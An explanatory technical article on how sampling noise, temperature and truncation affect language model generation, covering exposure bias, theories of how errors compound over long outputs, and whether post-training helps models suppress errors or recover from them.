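# Robustness of language model generation to sampling noise, and the effect of post-training

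## How language models are trained, sampled and post-trained

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and the full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a vocabulary size of roughly 128,000 tokens. To generate text, the model draws one token at random according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. The text it predicts from at each step, including its own earlier output, is called the prefix, or context.

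The randomness of those draws is called sampling noise. Each draw becomes part of the next prefix, so one unlucky token can affect everything after it. How serious this is depends on how the model learned to predict, how the software draws from the predictions, and what further training the model received before release.

### Predicting real text

A model that predicts only one token at a time still defines a probability for a whole text, by the chain rule:

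P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, each conditional on the tokens before it, then the phrase has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that any distribution over sequences can be factored this way. A perfect next-token predictor, sampled one token at a time, would therefore reproduce the distribution of human text exactly, so any drift away from human text has to come from imperfect predictions.

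A base model learns to predict the next token from a large corpus, which in DeepSeek's case held more than 32 trillion tokens. At each position, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the corpus. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.51 for a token the model gave a probability of 0.6 and 3.0 for one it gave 0.05. The average penalty is called the log loss, and training adjusts the network to reduce it.

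The prefixes in this procedure always come from the corpus. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model puts most of its probability on "Lyon", the loss at that position is high, but the next prefix still contains "Paris". The model is therefore not trained to continue from "Lyon". This is teacher forcing, and Bachmann and Nagarajan stress that it is distinct from autoregressive generation, in which the model's own tokens fill the prefix. The same arrangement is used in robotics and driving, where a learner copies recorded demonstrations by an expert, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats language modelling as one case of it. The mismatch between the prefixes in training and those in generation is called exposure bias, a term that *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) also applies to models that learn from another model's text.

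### Drawing a token

Before there are probabilities there are scores, which the literature calls logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The software divides every score by a number T, the temperature, then exponentiates and rescales so that the results sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities are those the model learned. Take an invented model with only four tokens to choose from after the prefix "She poured the tea into the":

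| Next token | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.718 | 0.600 | 0.487 |
| mug | 0.206 | 0.250 | 0.272 |
| pot | 0.056 | 0.100 | 0.148 |
| lamp | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.093 |

Temperature changes the tokens' relative probabilities but not their ranking. In a hundred such draws, "lamp" would appear on average about twice at temperature 0.7, five times at 1 and nine times at 1.5.

As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so has no sampling noise. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) note in *Turning Up the Heat* that greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive and generic text. Most deployed systems sample instead. The usual default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to La Rosa (2026) in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*.

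High temperatures are dangerous because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and their combined probability can be large. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off at "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At temperature 1, the model puts 98.3% on "light", and the six tokens they list take up practically all of the probability. At temperature 3, far above ordinary use, "light" falls to 34.4% and the same six tokens together hold only about 54%, so nearly half of all draws would land on other tokens.

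Truncation deals with this by deleting improbable tokens before the draw and rescaling what is left. The common methods differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. In the tea example at T = 1, k = 2 leaves "cup" at 0.706 and "mug" at 0.294.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 the set is "cup", "mug" and "pot", which together hold 0.95.
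- Min-p sets a bar at some fraction of the top token's probability and deletes whatever falls below it. With a fraction of 0.1 the bar stands at 0.06, and only "lamp" fails to clear it.

La Rosa tested these methods at their source papers' settings of k = 40, p = 0.95 and a min-p fraction of 0.05. The order in which the software applies temperature and truncation can change the result. Applying a temperature of 1.5 before min-p in the tea example lowers the threshold to 0.049 and raises the probability of "lamp" to 0.093, so "lamp" can be sampled again. The order doesn't affect top-k, because temperature never changes the ranking.

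Min-p scales its threshold with the top token's probability, so it removes more tokens when that probability is high and fewer when it is low. On the rainbow sentence at temperature 3, min-p leaves only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight". Top-p leaves "light" at 38.2%, with "water" and many other tokens still available. Any truncation also gives zero probability to some tokens that a human writer would have used.

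### Entropy, log loss and KL divergence

Putting numbers on that price takes two more quantities. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, as the average of −log p over draws from the distribution itself:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

In the tea example, the entropy at T = 1 is 1.033 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It falls to 0.804 at T = 0.7 and rises to 1.208 at T = 1.5. Greedy decoding has an entropy of zero, and four equally likely tokens would have an entropy of 1.386.

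The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly one distribution q stands in for another distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence D(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that human writers continue the tea sentence with exactly the probabilities in the T = 1 column. The divergence from that column to the T = 0.7 column is then 0.044 nats. Swapping the two columns gives 0.038 nats, because the measure is not symmetric. D(p ‖ q) is large mainly when q gives little probability to continuations that are likely under p, while D(q ‖ p) is large when q gives substantial probability to continuations that are unlikely under p.

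The log loss of q on text from p equals the entropy of p plus D(p ‖ q), an identity that *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses to relate different training objectives. Here the log loss is 1.033 + 0.044 = 1.077. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 has therefore made the model more certain, reducing its entropy from 1.033 to 0.804, but slightly worse at predicting what people write. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) reports the same trade-off in full-sized models. Lowering the temperature below 1 in several model families cut entropy and raised log loss on human text, and so did instruction tuning.

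For long texts, Cao and colleagues average entropy per step and log loss over different prefixes. Entropy per step is the model's uncertainty at a given position in its own output. Log loss at the same position is its penalty on human text, given a human prefix. A model can therefore have an excellent log loss and still become erratic when it writes, because log loss is measured only on prefixes that people wrote.

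### Who wrote the prefixes?

A base model continues documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Post-training covers several quite different procedures, and for studying sampling noise, the most useful distinction between them is where the prefixes used in training come from. Training is on-policy if the prefixes are the model's own current output, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else.

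| Procedure | Who writes the prefixes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People, or another model | The next token of the example, at every position |
| Off-policy distillation | A teacher model, or a fixed corpus | The teacher's probabilities or its chosen token, at every position |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | The teacher's probabilities, at every position |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | The model itself | A score from a model of human preferences, usually one per output |
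| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | The model itself | The result of an automatic check, usually one per output |

Supervised fine-tuning also uses teacher forcing, but on a smaller, more carefully selected corpus, typically of prompts with good answers. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher. In its older form, the student learns to predict how the teacher would continue text that the teacher wrote. *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays superb moves in positions a novice will seldom reach. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only grades it, so the student learns from prefixes it produced itself. For this reason, some developers treat on-policy training as a remedy for exposure bias. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*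 (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models trained with on-policy distillation.

Reinforcement learning drops the teacher's text altogether. The model writes a complete output, known as a rollout, something scores it, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable. In RLHF the score traditionally comes from a separate reward model that developers fit to human judgments. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training recipe, introduced the name RLVR for the variant that keeps the objective of RLHF but puts a verification function in place of the reward model. For mathematics the function may compare the final answer with a known one, and for code it may run a test suite. As *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective, training maximizes the average over the model's own rollouts of

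r(x, y) − β · D(model ‖ reference)

where r is 1 if rollout y passes the check for prompt x and 0 if it fails. The second term holds the model near a reference version of itself, with β setting how tightly. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples several rollouts for each prompt and judges each against the others. If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the update favours the tokens of those two and disfavours those of the other six.

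Such feedback provides little information. In an example from Thinking Machines, a model answers "21" to an arithmetic question, and the feedback indicates that the answer is wrong but not which step caused the error. The reward also applies to everything in a successful rollout. If one of the two successful rollouts contained a mistake and then a correction, the update makes both more likely. If the other contained no mistake, the update makes its error-free steps more likely.

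Released models have usually been through more than one of these procedures. For its V4 series, DeepSeek fine-tuned separate specialist models, applied reinforcement learning to each, and then used on-policy distillation to merge more than ten of them into a single student model. Comparing a base model with its released version therefore measures the combined effect of all the procedures used, and cannot by itself show that reinforcement learning caused any gain in stability.

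### Noise suppression and recovery

La Rosa's experiments suggest that post-training can make generation more robust to sampling noise. Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3-8B share a base model and differ only in their post-training. When La Rosa raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 percentage points of accuracy on fifty questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and Hermes-3-8B lost 19. The losses came from outputs that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. The experiment was not designed to identify which part of the post-training caused the difference, and two explanations fit the result equally well.

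One way a model can be steadier is through noise suppression, which means it gives bad tokens less probability and so draws them less often. A model can do this without having learned anything about mistakes. If post-training only doubled every gap between the scores, sampling the new model at temperature 1.4 would be the same as sampling the old one at 0.7. "Lamp" would turn up in 2% of draws instead of 9%, and the model would look twice as tolerant of temperature.

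The other is recovery, where the steadier model draws bad tokens as often as before but gets back to a good continuation afterwards. For example, a reasoning model might make an arithmetic slip and redo the sum two lines later. How much recovery can help depends partly on the task. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter as the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Someone competent can repair any slip when this loss is small, but skill at recovery helps little when it is large, as with a wrong final answer that the model has already submitted.

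Success rates alone are not enough to tell whether a model draws fewer bad tokens or recovers from them more often. Suppose a model draws a bad token once in a hundred steps and fails to recover from one bad token in ten. Over 1,000 tokens, it draws about ten bad tokens, and an average of one ruins the output. Halving either rate lowers that average to one half. An experimenter can tell the two resulting models apart by inserting the same bad token into each model's prefix and letting it continue, although the model with the sharper distribution will still draw fewer new bad tokens as it recovers.

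The main questions are whether sampling noise moves a model's output away from the kind of text it was trained on, how the resulting errors grow over long outputs, and whether post-training, especially reinforcement learning, makes generation more stable. Where it does, a further question is how much of the gain comes from suppressing noise and how much from recovering from the errors it causes.

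## What it means for sampled text to leave the training distribution

People who say that a model's output goes "off distribution" may be making any of three claims:

- A particular sampled text is new or very improbable.
- The distribution of sampled texts differs from that of real texts, so that some kinds of text appear more or less often than they should.
- The model predicts the next token worse after prefixes it has sampled than after prefixes from real text.

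The concern that errors lead to further errors is about how well the model predicts the next token after text it has generated itself. These predictions have not necessarily become worse just because a sampled text is improbable or because the distribution of sampled text differs from that of the training text.

### Improbable texts and shifted distributions

Every long text is improbable. If human writing has an average entropy of 2 nats per token, a typical human text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁶⁹, and almost certainly nobody has written it before. A sampled text can be just as improbable and still be ordinary. An unusually high probability can be a worse sign than a low one. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) cites evidence that neural models give considerable probability to a short phrase repeated over and over.

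Detecting a difference between two distributions takes many texts. The usual measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no texts in common.

Even a large distance doesn't imply worse predictions, as a small example from *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) helps to show. Each text has two tokens, each either A or B, and the four combinations are equally common in real texts. A model starts with A 90% of the time. Its prediction of the second token is off by a distance of 0.4 after A and exactly right after B. Its average error is therefore 0.2 on real prefixes, half of which are A, and 0.36 on its own prefixes, 90% of which are A.

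If the same model instead starts with B 90% of the time, its prefixes are as far from the real ones as before, but its average error on them is only 0.04. A difference in average error between real and sampled prefixes does imply that the prefixes are distributed differently.

He et al. doubt that ordinary training would produce the harmful version. If the model predicts better after B, more of the training texts probably began with B, so training should also have made B the more probable first token.

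### Sampling from a perfect model

If a model's next-token probabilities matched the training distribution exactly after every prefix, then by the chain rule, text sampled from it at temperature 1 would follow that distribution at any length.

If a model's predictions match the training distribution perfectly, its samples follow that distribution too, however unlucky the draws are. Suppose 5% of writers who begin "She poured the tea into the" continue with "lamp". A perfect model does so equally often, then continues as those writers would, perhaps with a joke or a correction. It makes and corrects mistakes as often as people do. Randomness does harm only if the model's predictions are wrong or the software samples from altered probabilities.

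Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the chain-rule argument concerns only what a next-token predictor can represent, not whether training will find a good one.

Changing how text is sampled shifts the output of even a perfect model. In the tea example, people choose "cup" with probability 0.6, and the model at temperature 0.7 chooses it with probability 0.718. The total variation distance for this choice is 0.118. In a text with 100 similar choices, people would choose the most probable option about 60 times, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the model would choose it about 72 times. No single choice looks wrong, but the texts as a group are noticeably more predictable than human ones. A temperature of 1.5 makes them less predictable than human ones.

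Truncation can cause a larger shift. Top-k with k = 2 removes "pot" and "lamp", which together hold 0.15 of the probability. Over twenty such choices, only 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, of human texts would use only the remaining options. The truncated model could never write the other 96%, and the total variation distance is 0.96. Developers accept such shifts because an imperfect model's improbable tokens include many bad ones. Sampled text can thus be far from the training distribution and still be better than the model's untruncated text at temperature 1.

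### How small errors per token add up

For a model that is nearly perfect, the KL divergence gives a way to relate errors on single tokens to the distribution of whole texts. Let P be the distribution of human texts and Q the distribution the model samples from. The chain rule for KL divergence is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[ D(P(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁)) ],

where the average runs over prefixes drawn from P. Each term is the model's log loss at that position minus the entropy of human text there. Teacher forcing therefore minimizes the divergence between real texts and the distribution the model samples from at temperature 1, as He and colleagues also observe. A low log loss on human prefixes does limit how far the model's own texts can stray.

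Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a bound on the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P ‖ Q) / 2)

With an average error of 0.001 nats per token, the divergence over n tokens is 0.001n. The last column of the table gives the exact distance for one such model. Its predictions are right except that, at every step, it gives 0.1% of the probability to tokens that no person would write there. Its error per token is therefore −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats.

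| Length in tokens | Total divergence (nats) | Pinsker's bound | Exact distance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

A bound of 0.22 means that no property of a text, such as containing a contradiction, can be more than 22 percentage points more common in samples than in human writing. The bound reaches 1 at 2,000 tokens and is useless from there on, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. With larger errors, it reaches 1 much sooner. If every token were a choice like the one in the tea example, sampling a perfect model at temperature 0.7 would add 0.044 nats per token, and the bound would reach 1 after about 45 tokens.

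A large divergence over a long text may be harmless. A model that writes "begin" slightly too often where people write "start" is easy to identify from a long enough output, even though its writing is no worse. The divergence measures word preferences like this one in the same unit as arithmetic errors and adds them together.

In the example with wasted probability, no training text contains any of the stray tokens, so the model never trains on a prefix that includes one. After drawing one, the model might return to sensible text or write nonsense to the end, and its log loss on human text would be the same either way.

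### Exposure bias and Schmidt's objection

Exposure bias, in its exact sense, is the cost of that gap in training. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define it for a student model that learns from a teacher:

exposure bias = E over student prefixes [ D(teacher ‖ student) ] − E over teacher prefixes [ D(teacher ‖ student) ]

Both terms compare the two models' predictions for the next token. The definition corresponds to the claim about worse predictions. The value can be negative and does not measure overall quality. He et al. note that a model that ignored context when picking each word would have no exposure bias.

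Applying the definition requires a reference distribution for what should follow a prefix that no person wrote. No corpus can supply that distribution, so experimenters use another model, usually a larger or better-trained one. Strictly speaking, their experiments measure how well one model imitates another.

Schmidt objects to calling teacher forcing flawed. Real prefixes appear in training simply because developers maximize the likelihood of real texts, and the chain rule splits that likelihood into one term per token. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution exactly this way. Schmidt concludes that what people call exposure bias is a failure to generalize, and that they judge this failure by a standard other than likelihood, which they usually don't state.

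Part of the argument is that a test score cannot distinguish between a model that gives probability to good sentences found in neither the training set nor the test set and one that gives the same probability to malformed sentences. Either way, less probability is left for the test sentences, and the score falls by the same amount. On this view, remedies that mix the model's own words into the training prefixes are forms of regularization, meaning they discourage the model from fitting its training data too closely.

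The objection is correct about the objective, but trained models can still do badly on prefixes they generate themselves. Log loss weights each prefix by how often people write it. A prefix that occurs once in a billion texts has almost no influence on training, but an imperfect model may generate it far more often. With finite data and limited capacity, the remaining errors can be concentrated on such prefixes. Schmidt's account and the usual one therefore predict much the same behaviour, but they differ on the remedy, because Schmidt's account implies that better generalization from real text would be enough.

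### Two early measurements

Before the current generation of models, researchers disagreed about whether language models suffer from exposure bias in practice. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He et al.) tested this with a 16-layer transformer trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. The model received a short prompt followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens, either from a real article or from the model itself, and wrote 20 more tokens. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real prefixes should have been clearly better than those of model-written prefixes, and the gap should have grown with prefix length.

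The difference was about 1% on several automatic measures of quality and diversity, and it did not grow with length. Human raters found a similar difference in quality and a difference of about 3% in how well the continuation fitted its context. Shuffling the words of real prefixes had a larger effect, lowering BLEU, a score for overlap with reference texts, by 6% at 20 tokens and 10% at 60.

In a second test that came closer to the exact definition, He et al. treated a trained model as the true distribution, trained a smaller model on its samples, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. The smaller model's error was only 1% to 3% larger on prefixes it had generated itself than on prefixes from the larger model by one measure of distance, and 1% or less by another. On shuffled prefixes, the error was almost 90% larger.

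They also let the model write for a while after a shuffled prefix before scoring its text. The damage shrank as the model wrote more, a tendency they called self-recovery. They suggested that self-recovery might explain why errors don't build up in ordinary generation.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, and used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the reference. From 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens, the small model wrote continuations up to a total length of 512. At each step they computed the divergence between the two models' predictions, and they summed it over the text to get R(l), the accumulated error up to length l. They then compared R(l) with what the error would have been had every prefix come from the reference:

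excess error = (R(l) − l·ε) / (l·ε) × 100%

Here ε is the average error per token on the reference's prefixes. The excess grew almost linearly with length, so the accumulated error grew almost quadratically, near the worst case that theory allows. Its size depended on the decoding method:

| Decoding method | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 beams | 69.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 61.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 48.7% |
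| Temperature 1 | 39.4% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35.4% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 24.8% |

The two methods without sampling noise, greedy decoding and beam search, had the largest excess. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable. Greedy decoding tended to fall into loops, in one case repeating a sentence about a naval blockade, and such loops are very unlike the reference's text. More randomness broke them up. The measure covers how well the model predicts after the prefixes it has produced, but not the direct harm from drawing more improbable tokens, so the low figure for temperature 1.2 doesn't make that the best setting.

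Perplexity, the exponential of the log loss, is the standard score for language models. It did not capture the problem because evaluators compute it on human prefixes. In Arora and colleagues' data, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on the reference's prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own prefixes.

The two results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues tested prefixes of up to about 100 tokens, while the later experiment used total lengths of up to 512. If excess error rises in proportion to length, 39% at 512 tokens corresponds to roughly 5% at 60. The experiments also used different measures. Both distances that He and colleagues used are bounded, but KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few very bad prefixes can dominate the average.

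In the later design, the small GPT-2 was trained on general web text and its reference was tuned to Wikipedia, so part of the excess may come from the difference between the two corpora. The evidence is consistent with an effect that is small in short texts and substantial in longer ones, at least for models of that size and period.

### Newer measurements

More recent figures come mainly from distillation, where the teacher serves as the reference. *MiniLLM* (2023) and several later studies adopted the excess-error formula. *PromptKD* (2024) found that excess error still grew with length under most distillation methods, but stayed lower when students trained on their own responses. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reported that exposure bias persists in models that handle images as well as text. *DistillLens* (2026) reduced exposure bias by making students match the teacher's intermediate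 layers as well as its output, though its students had at most 1.1 billion parameters.

The effect also occurs in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over many passes instead of generating them from left to right. *MemDLM* (2026) measured the ratio of such a model's loss on contexts it had filled in itself to its loss on clean contexts, and found that the ratio rose steeply towards the end of generation.

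Percentages of excess error are hard to compare between models because each model's excess is divided by its own error on the reference's prefixes. Suppose one model has an error of 0.10 on those prefixes and 0.14 on prefixes it generated, and a better model has 0.05 and 0.08. The first model's excess error is 40% and the better model's is 60%, even though the better model has a smaller error on both kinds of prefix and a smaller gap between them.

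Benchmark scores give less direct evidence. In *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student scored 58.0% on the mathematics test MATH500, below the 60.2% it had reached with a good prompt and no training. When training gave more weight to the teacher's tokens that the student was itself likely to produce, the score rose to 62.6%. The same change made almost no difference on GSM8K, a test of easier word problems. A poor match between the teacher's prefixes and the student's would explain the MATH500 result, but accuracy alone cannot establish the cause.

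Wang and colleagues measured exposure bias in models trained with hard labels (single tokens sampled from the teacher) and soft labels (the teacher's full distribution). In a Qwen2.5 student of the same size, adding hard labels to soft ones made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's prefixes, but it reduced exposure bias and raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.9 to 53.6. The quality of the generated text improved while the fit measured in training worsened, as one would expect from Arora and colleagues' analysis of perplexity.

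To obtain exact values, Wang and colleagues also built three artificial languages with 64 tokens each, in which a script plays the teacher and every correct probability is known. They trained small transformers on texts of 35 to 47 tokens and found positive exposure bias in every case:

| Artificial language | Soft labels | Hard labels | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.175 | 0.064 | 0.047 |
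| Mathematics | 0.148 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| Code | 0.082 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Wang and colleagues then forced each possible token at each position, let the teacher continue, and calculated how much the student's later loss changed. The large effects were mostly at tokens that decide the meaning, such as an operator in a calculation, where only one choice may be right. They call these positions "bridges", and use "gardens" for positions where many choices would work, such as where "great" could replace "excellent". Students trained on soft labels did worse at bridges than students trained on hard labels, but better at gardens.

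A student's exposure bias can fall without the student getting better at dealing with its mistakes. Hard labels also gave students sharper distributions, which can reduce exposure bias just by suppressing noise. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, changing the temperature of the training targets at all positions produced more than half of the best mixture's gain, so much of the improvement did not depend on treating bridges and gardens differently.

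## How fast errors can compound

In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the excess error of a small GPT-2 grew almost in proportion to the length of the text it generated. Some theorists predict that long outputs will almost certainly fail, while others prove that under certain conditions the loss need not depend on length. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how well the model can learn the right distribution and what happens after a mistake.

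### LeCun's argument

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was then also Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, drew all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the output outside the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

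P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula:

- The error rate e is the same at every position.
- Errors at different positions are independent.
- The model never recovers from an error.

LeCun acknowledged the second assumption in his slides for a September 2025 seminar, which included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to the trade publication PPC Land.

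With e = 0.001, the formula gives a success rate of 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.7% at 5,000. The success rate halves about every 0.693/e tokens, or 693 tokens here. If better training halves e to 0.0005, the output can be only twice as long for the same success rate. The rate is then 8% at 5,000 tokens and 0.7% at 10,000.

LeCun applied the same reasoning to post-training. He wrote, in posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs inevitably err"), that RLHF may reduce e but leaves generation "subject to exponential divergence". If he is right, post-training could make long outputs more reliable only by suppressing noise, and the gain would disappear at some greater length.

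Even greedy decoding, which has no sampling noise, has an e above zero, because the most probable token is sometimes wrong. The argument therefore applies to any model that generates one token at a time and cannot revise earlier tokens.

### Constant and independent errors

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the assumption of a constant rate. It divides the n tokens of an output into k key tokens and n − k others, which syntax and context largely determine, and gives each group its own error rate:

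P(correct) = (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The key tokens resemble the "bridges" that Wang and colleagues found in their artificial languages. Suppose an output of 5,000 tokens has 50 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the rest have an error rate of one in a million. The success rate is then 60%. A constant error rate equal to the average, about 0.0001 per token, would also give 60%. At a fixed length, concentrating the errors on a few tokens therefore makes almost no difference to the success rate.

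The effect of length on the success rate depends on whether the number of key tokens also grows. If an output of 10,000 tokens still has only 50 key tokens, the success rate stays at 60%. If it has 100, the success rate falls to 36%, and continued growth at this rate makes success decline exponentially with length. A longer answer may only explain the same few decisions in more detail, but a proof that is twice as long probably contains more decisions. More generally, if every token has an error rate below 1, the probability of a flawless output approaches a limit above zero as length increases only if the error rates at all positions add up to a finite number.

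LeCun's e is the probability that the next token leaves the tree of correct answers, given that the answer has stayed inside it so far. If that probability is the same after every correct prefix, the formula follows without any further assumption, including independence. Independence matters when someone estimates e by counting errors over many outputs and then puts the average into the formula.

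Suppose a model never makes an error on half of its prompts and has an error rate of 0.002 per token on the other half. The average error rate is 0.001, which would give a success rate of 0.7% at 5,000 tokens if it applied to every prompt. The actual success rate is 50%, because the easy prompts always succeed and the hard ones almost always fail. Errors that come in bursts have a similar effect. If outputs of 5,000 tokens average five errors each, but the errors always come in bursts of five, then outputs average one burst each and about 37% contain no errors.

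The formula overestimates how fast errors compound in both examples, but it can also underestimate it. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on repetitive tasks fell faster than exponentially once outputs passed a certain length.

### Returning to the right track

Miranda proposes a simple alternative to the third assumption, a chain with two states. At each token, a model that is on the right track leaves it with probability a, and a model that is off track returns with probability b. If the model starts on track, the probability that it is off track after t tokens is

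P(off track) = a/(a + b) · [1 − (1 − a − b)ᵗ]

If a model goes off track with probability a = 0.001 per token and returns with probability b = 0.05, each excursion lasts 20 tokens on average. The probability of being off track rises to about 2% within the first hundred tokens and stays there, however long the output gets. If the model returns ten times more slowly, the probability levels off at about 17%.

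| Length in tokens | No step wrong | On track at the end, b = 0.005 | On track at the end, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 83% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 83% | 98% |

All the models in the table make their first error at the same rate, so the "no step wrong" column applies to all of them. LeCun's formula is correct for that column but wrong for the other two, where success means the output ends correctly.

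Which meaning applies depends on the task. A model copying a 5,000-digit number, with no way to delete a digit, must get every step right. So must an agent that can make irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file. A model that reasons before it answers usually only has to get the final answer right, and its reasoning may contain any number of mistakes that it later corrects.

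LeCun's tree has the same ambiguity. If the tree includes solutions that contain a slip and then correct it, e covers only mistakes that the model cannot repair. If the tree includes only flawless solutions, e is much larger, but a model that leaves the tree can still reach the right final answer.

LeCun's remark about RLHF leaves out the possibility that post-training helps a model recover from errors. Without recovery, a lower error rate only postpones failure. In the two-state chain, post-training that raised b from zero to 0.005 would lift the 5,000-token success rate from 0.7% to 83%, even if the model made errors as often as before. When b is already 0.05, either halving a or doubling b cuts the long-run share of time off track from 2% to 1%.

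Real models probably make some errors that they never repair. If one departure in a hundred is permanent, the success rate is 93% at 5,000 tokens and about 37% at 100,000. Success again declines exponentially, but at a hundredth of the speed. Measured success rates limit how often such errors can occur. If a model still gets 90% of its answers right after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and the error rate is constant, it can make an irreparable error no more than about once in 95,000 tokens.

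Miranda is interested in systems that include a verifier, such as the checker for the proof language Lean, which can reject an invalid step so that the model tries again. If each step of a 100-step proof has a 10% chance of being wrong, an unchecked proof succeeds about three times in 100,000. With a perfect verifier and up to five independent attempts at each step, the success rate is 99.9%. This calculation is optimistic because a valid step may not help complete the proof, and a model that fails once is likely to fail again in the same way. Miranda suggests fitting both the exponential formula and the recoverable chain to curves of success against length to see which better describes real systems.

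Some recent theory still assumes that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) studies how quickly the chance of an acceptable output falls as the output gets longer. It measures the distance between the output and a correct one, and assumes that adding tokens never reduces that distance. This is reasonable for exact copying but harder to defend for a computer program, where a later line can overwrite a wrong value before anything uses it.

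### Replies and a second version of the argument

Much of the early debate took place on the forum LessWrong, where *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a defence of LeCun by a user named Razied. In Razied's example, a chatbot writing chess commentary claims that the queen has been captured when it has not. Chess books don't make this kind of mistake, so the prefix is unlike anything in the training data. The model treats the false claim as true, which leads to further mistakes and eventually to nonsensical moves.

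Razied attributed the problem to a lack of training data rather than to generating one token at a time. Razied thought a model trained on enough examples of mistakes followed by corrections would stay coherent, because it would correct small deviations as they arose, but that such a dataset would need to be many times larger than the internet. The post's author replied that a model may need far fewer examples if it can learn general patterns of human thought from text, but called this speculative.

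*Beyond Exponential Decay* credits the writer Gwern with a blunter objection, that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error can therefore fall as well as rise, which contradicts the third assumption and refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate. The objection does not establish how often models correct themselves, and the size of b determines whether the two-state chain levels off at 2% or at 50%.

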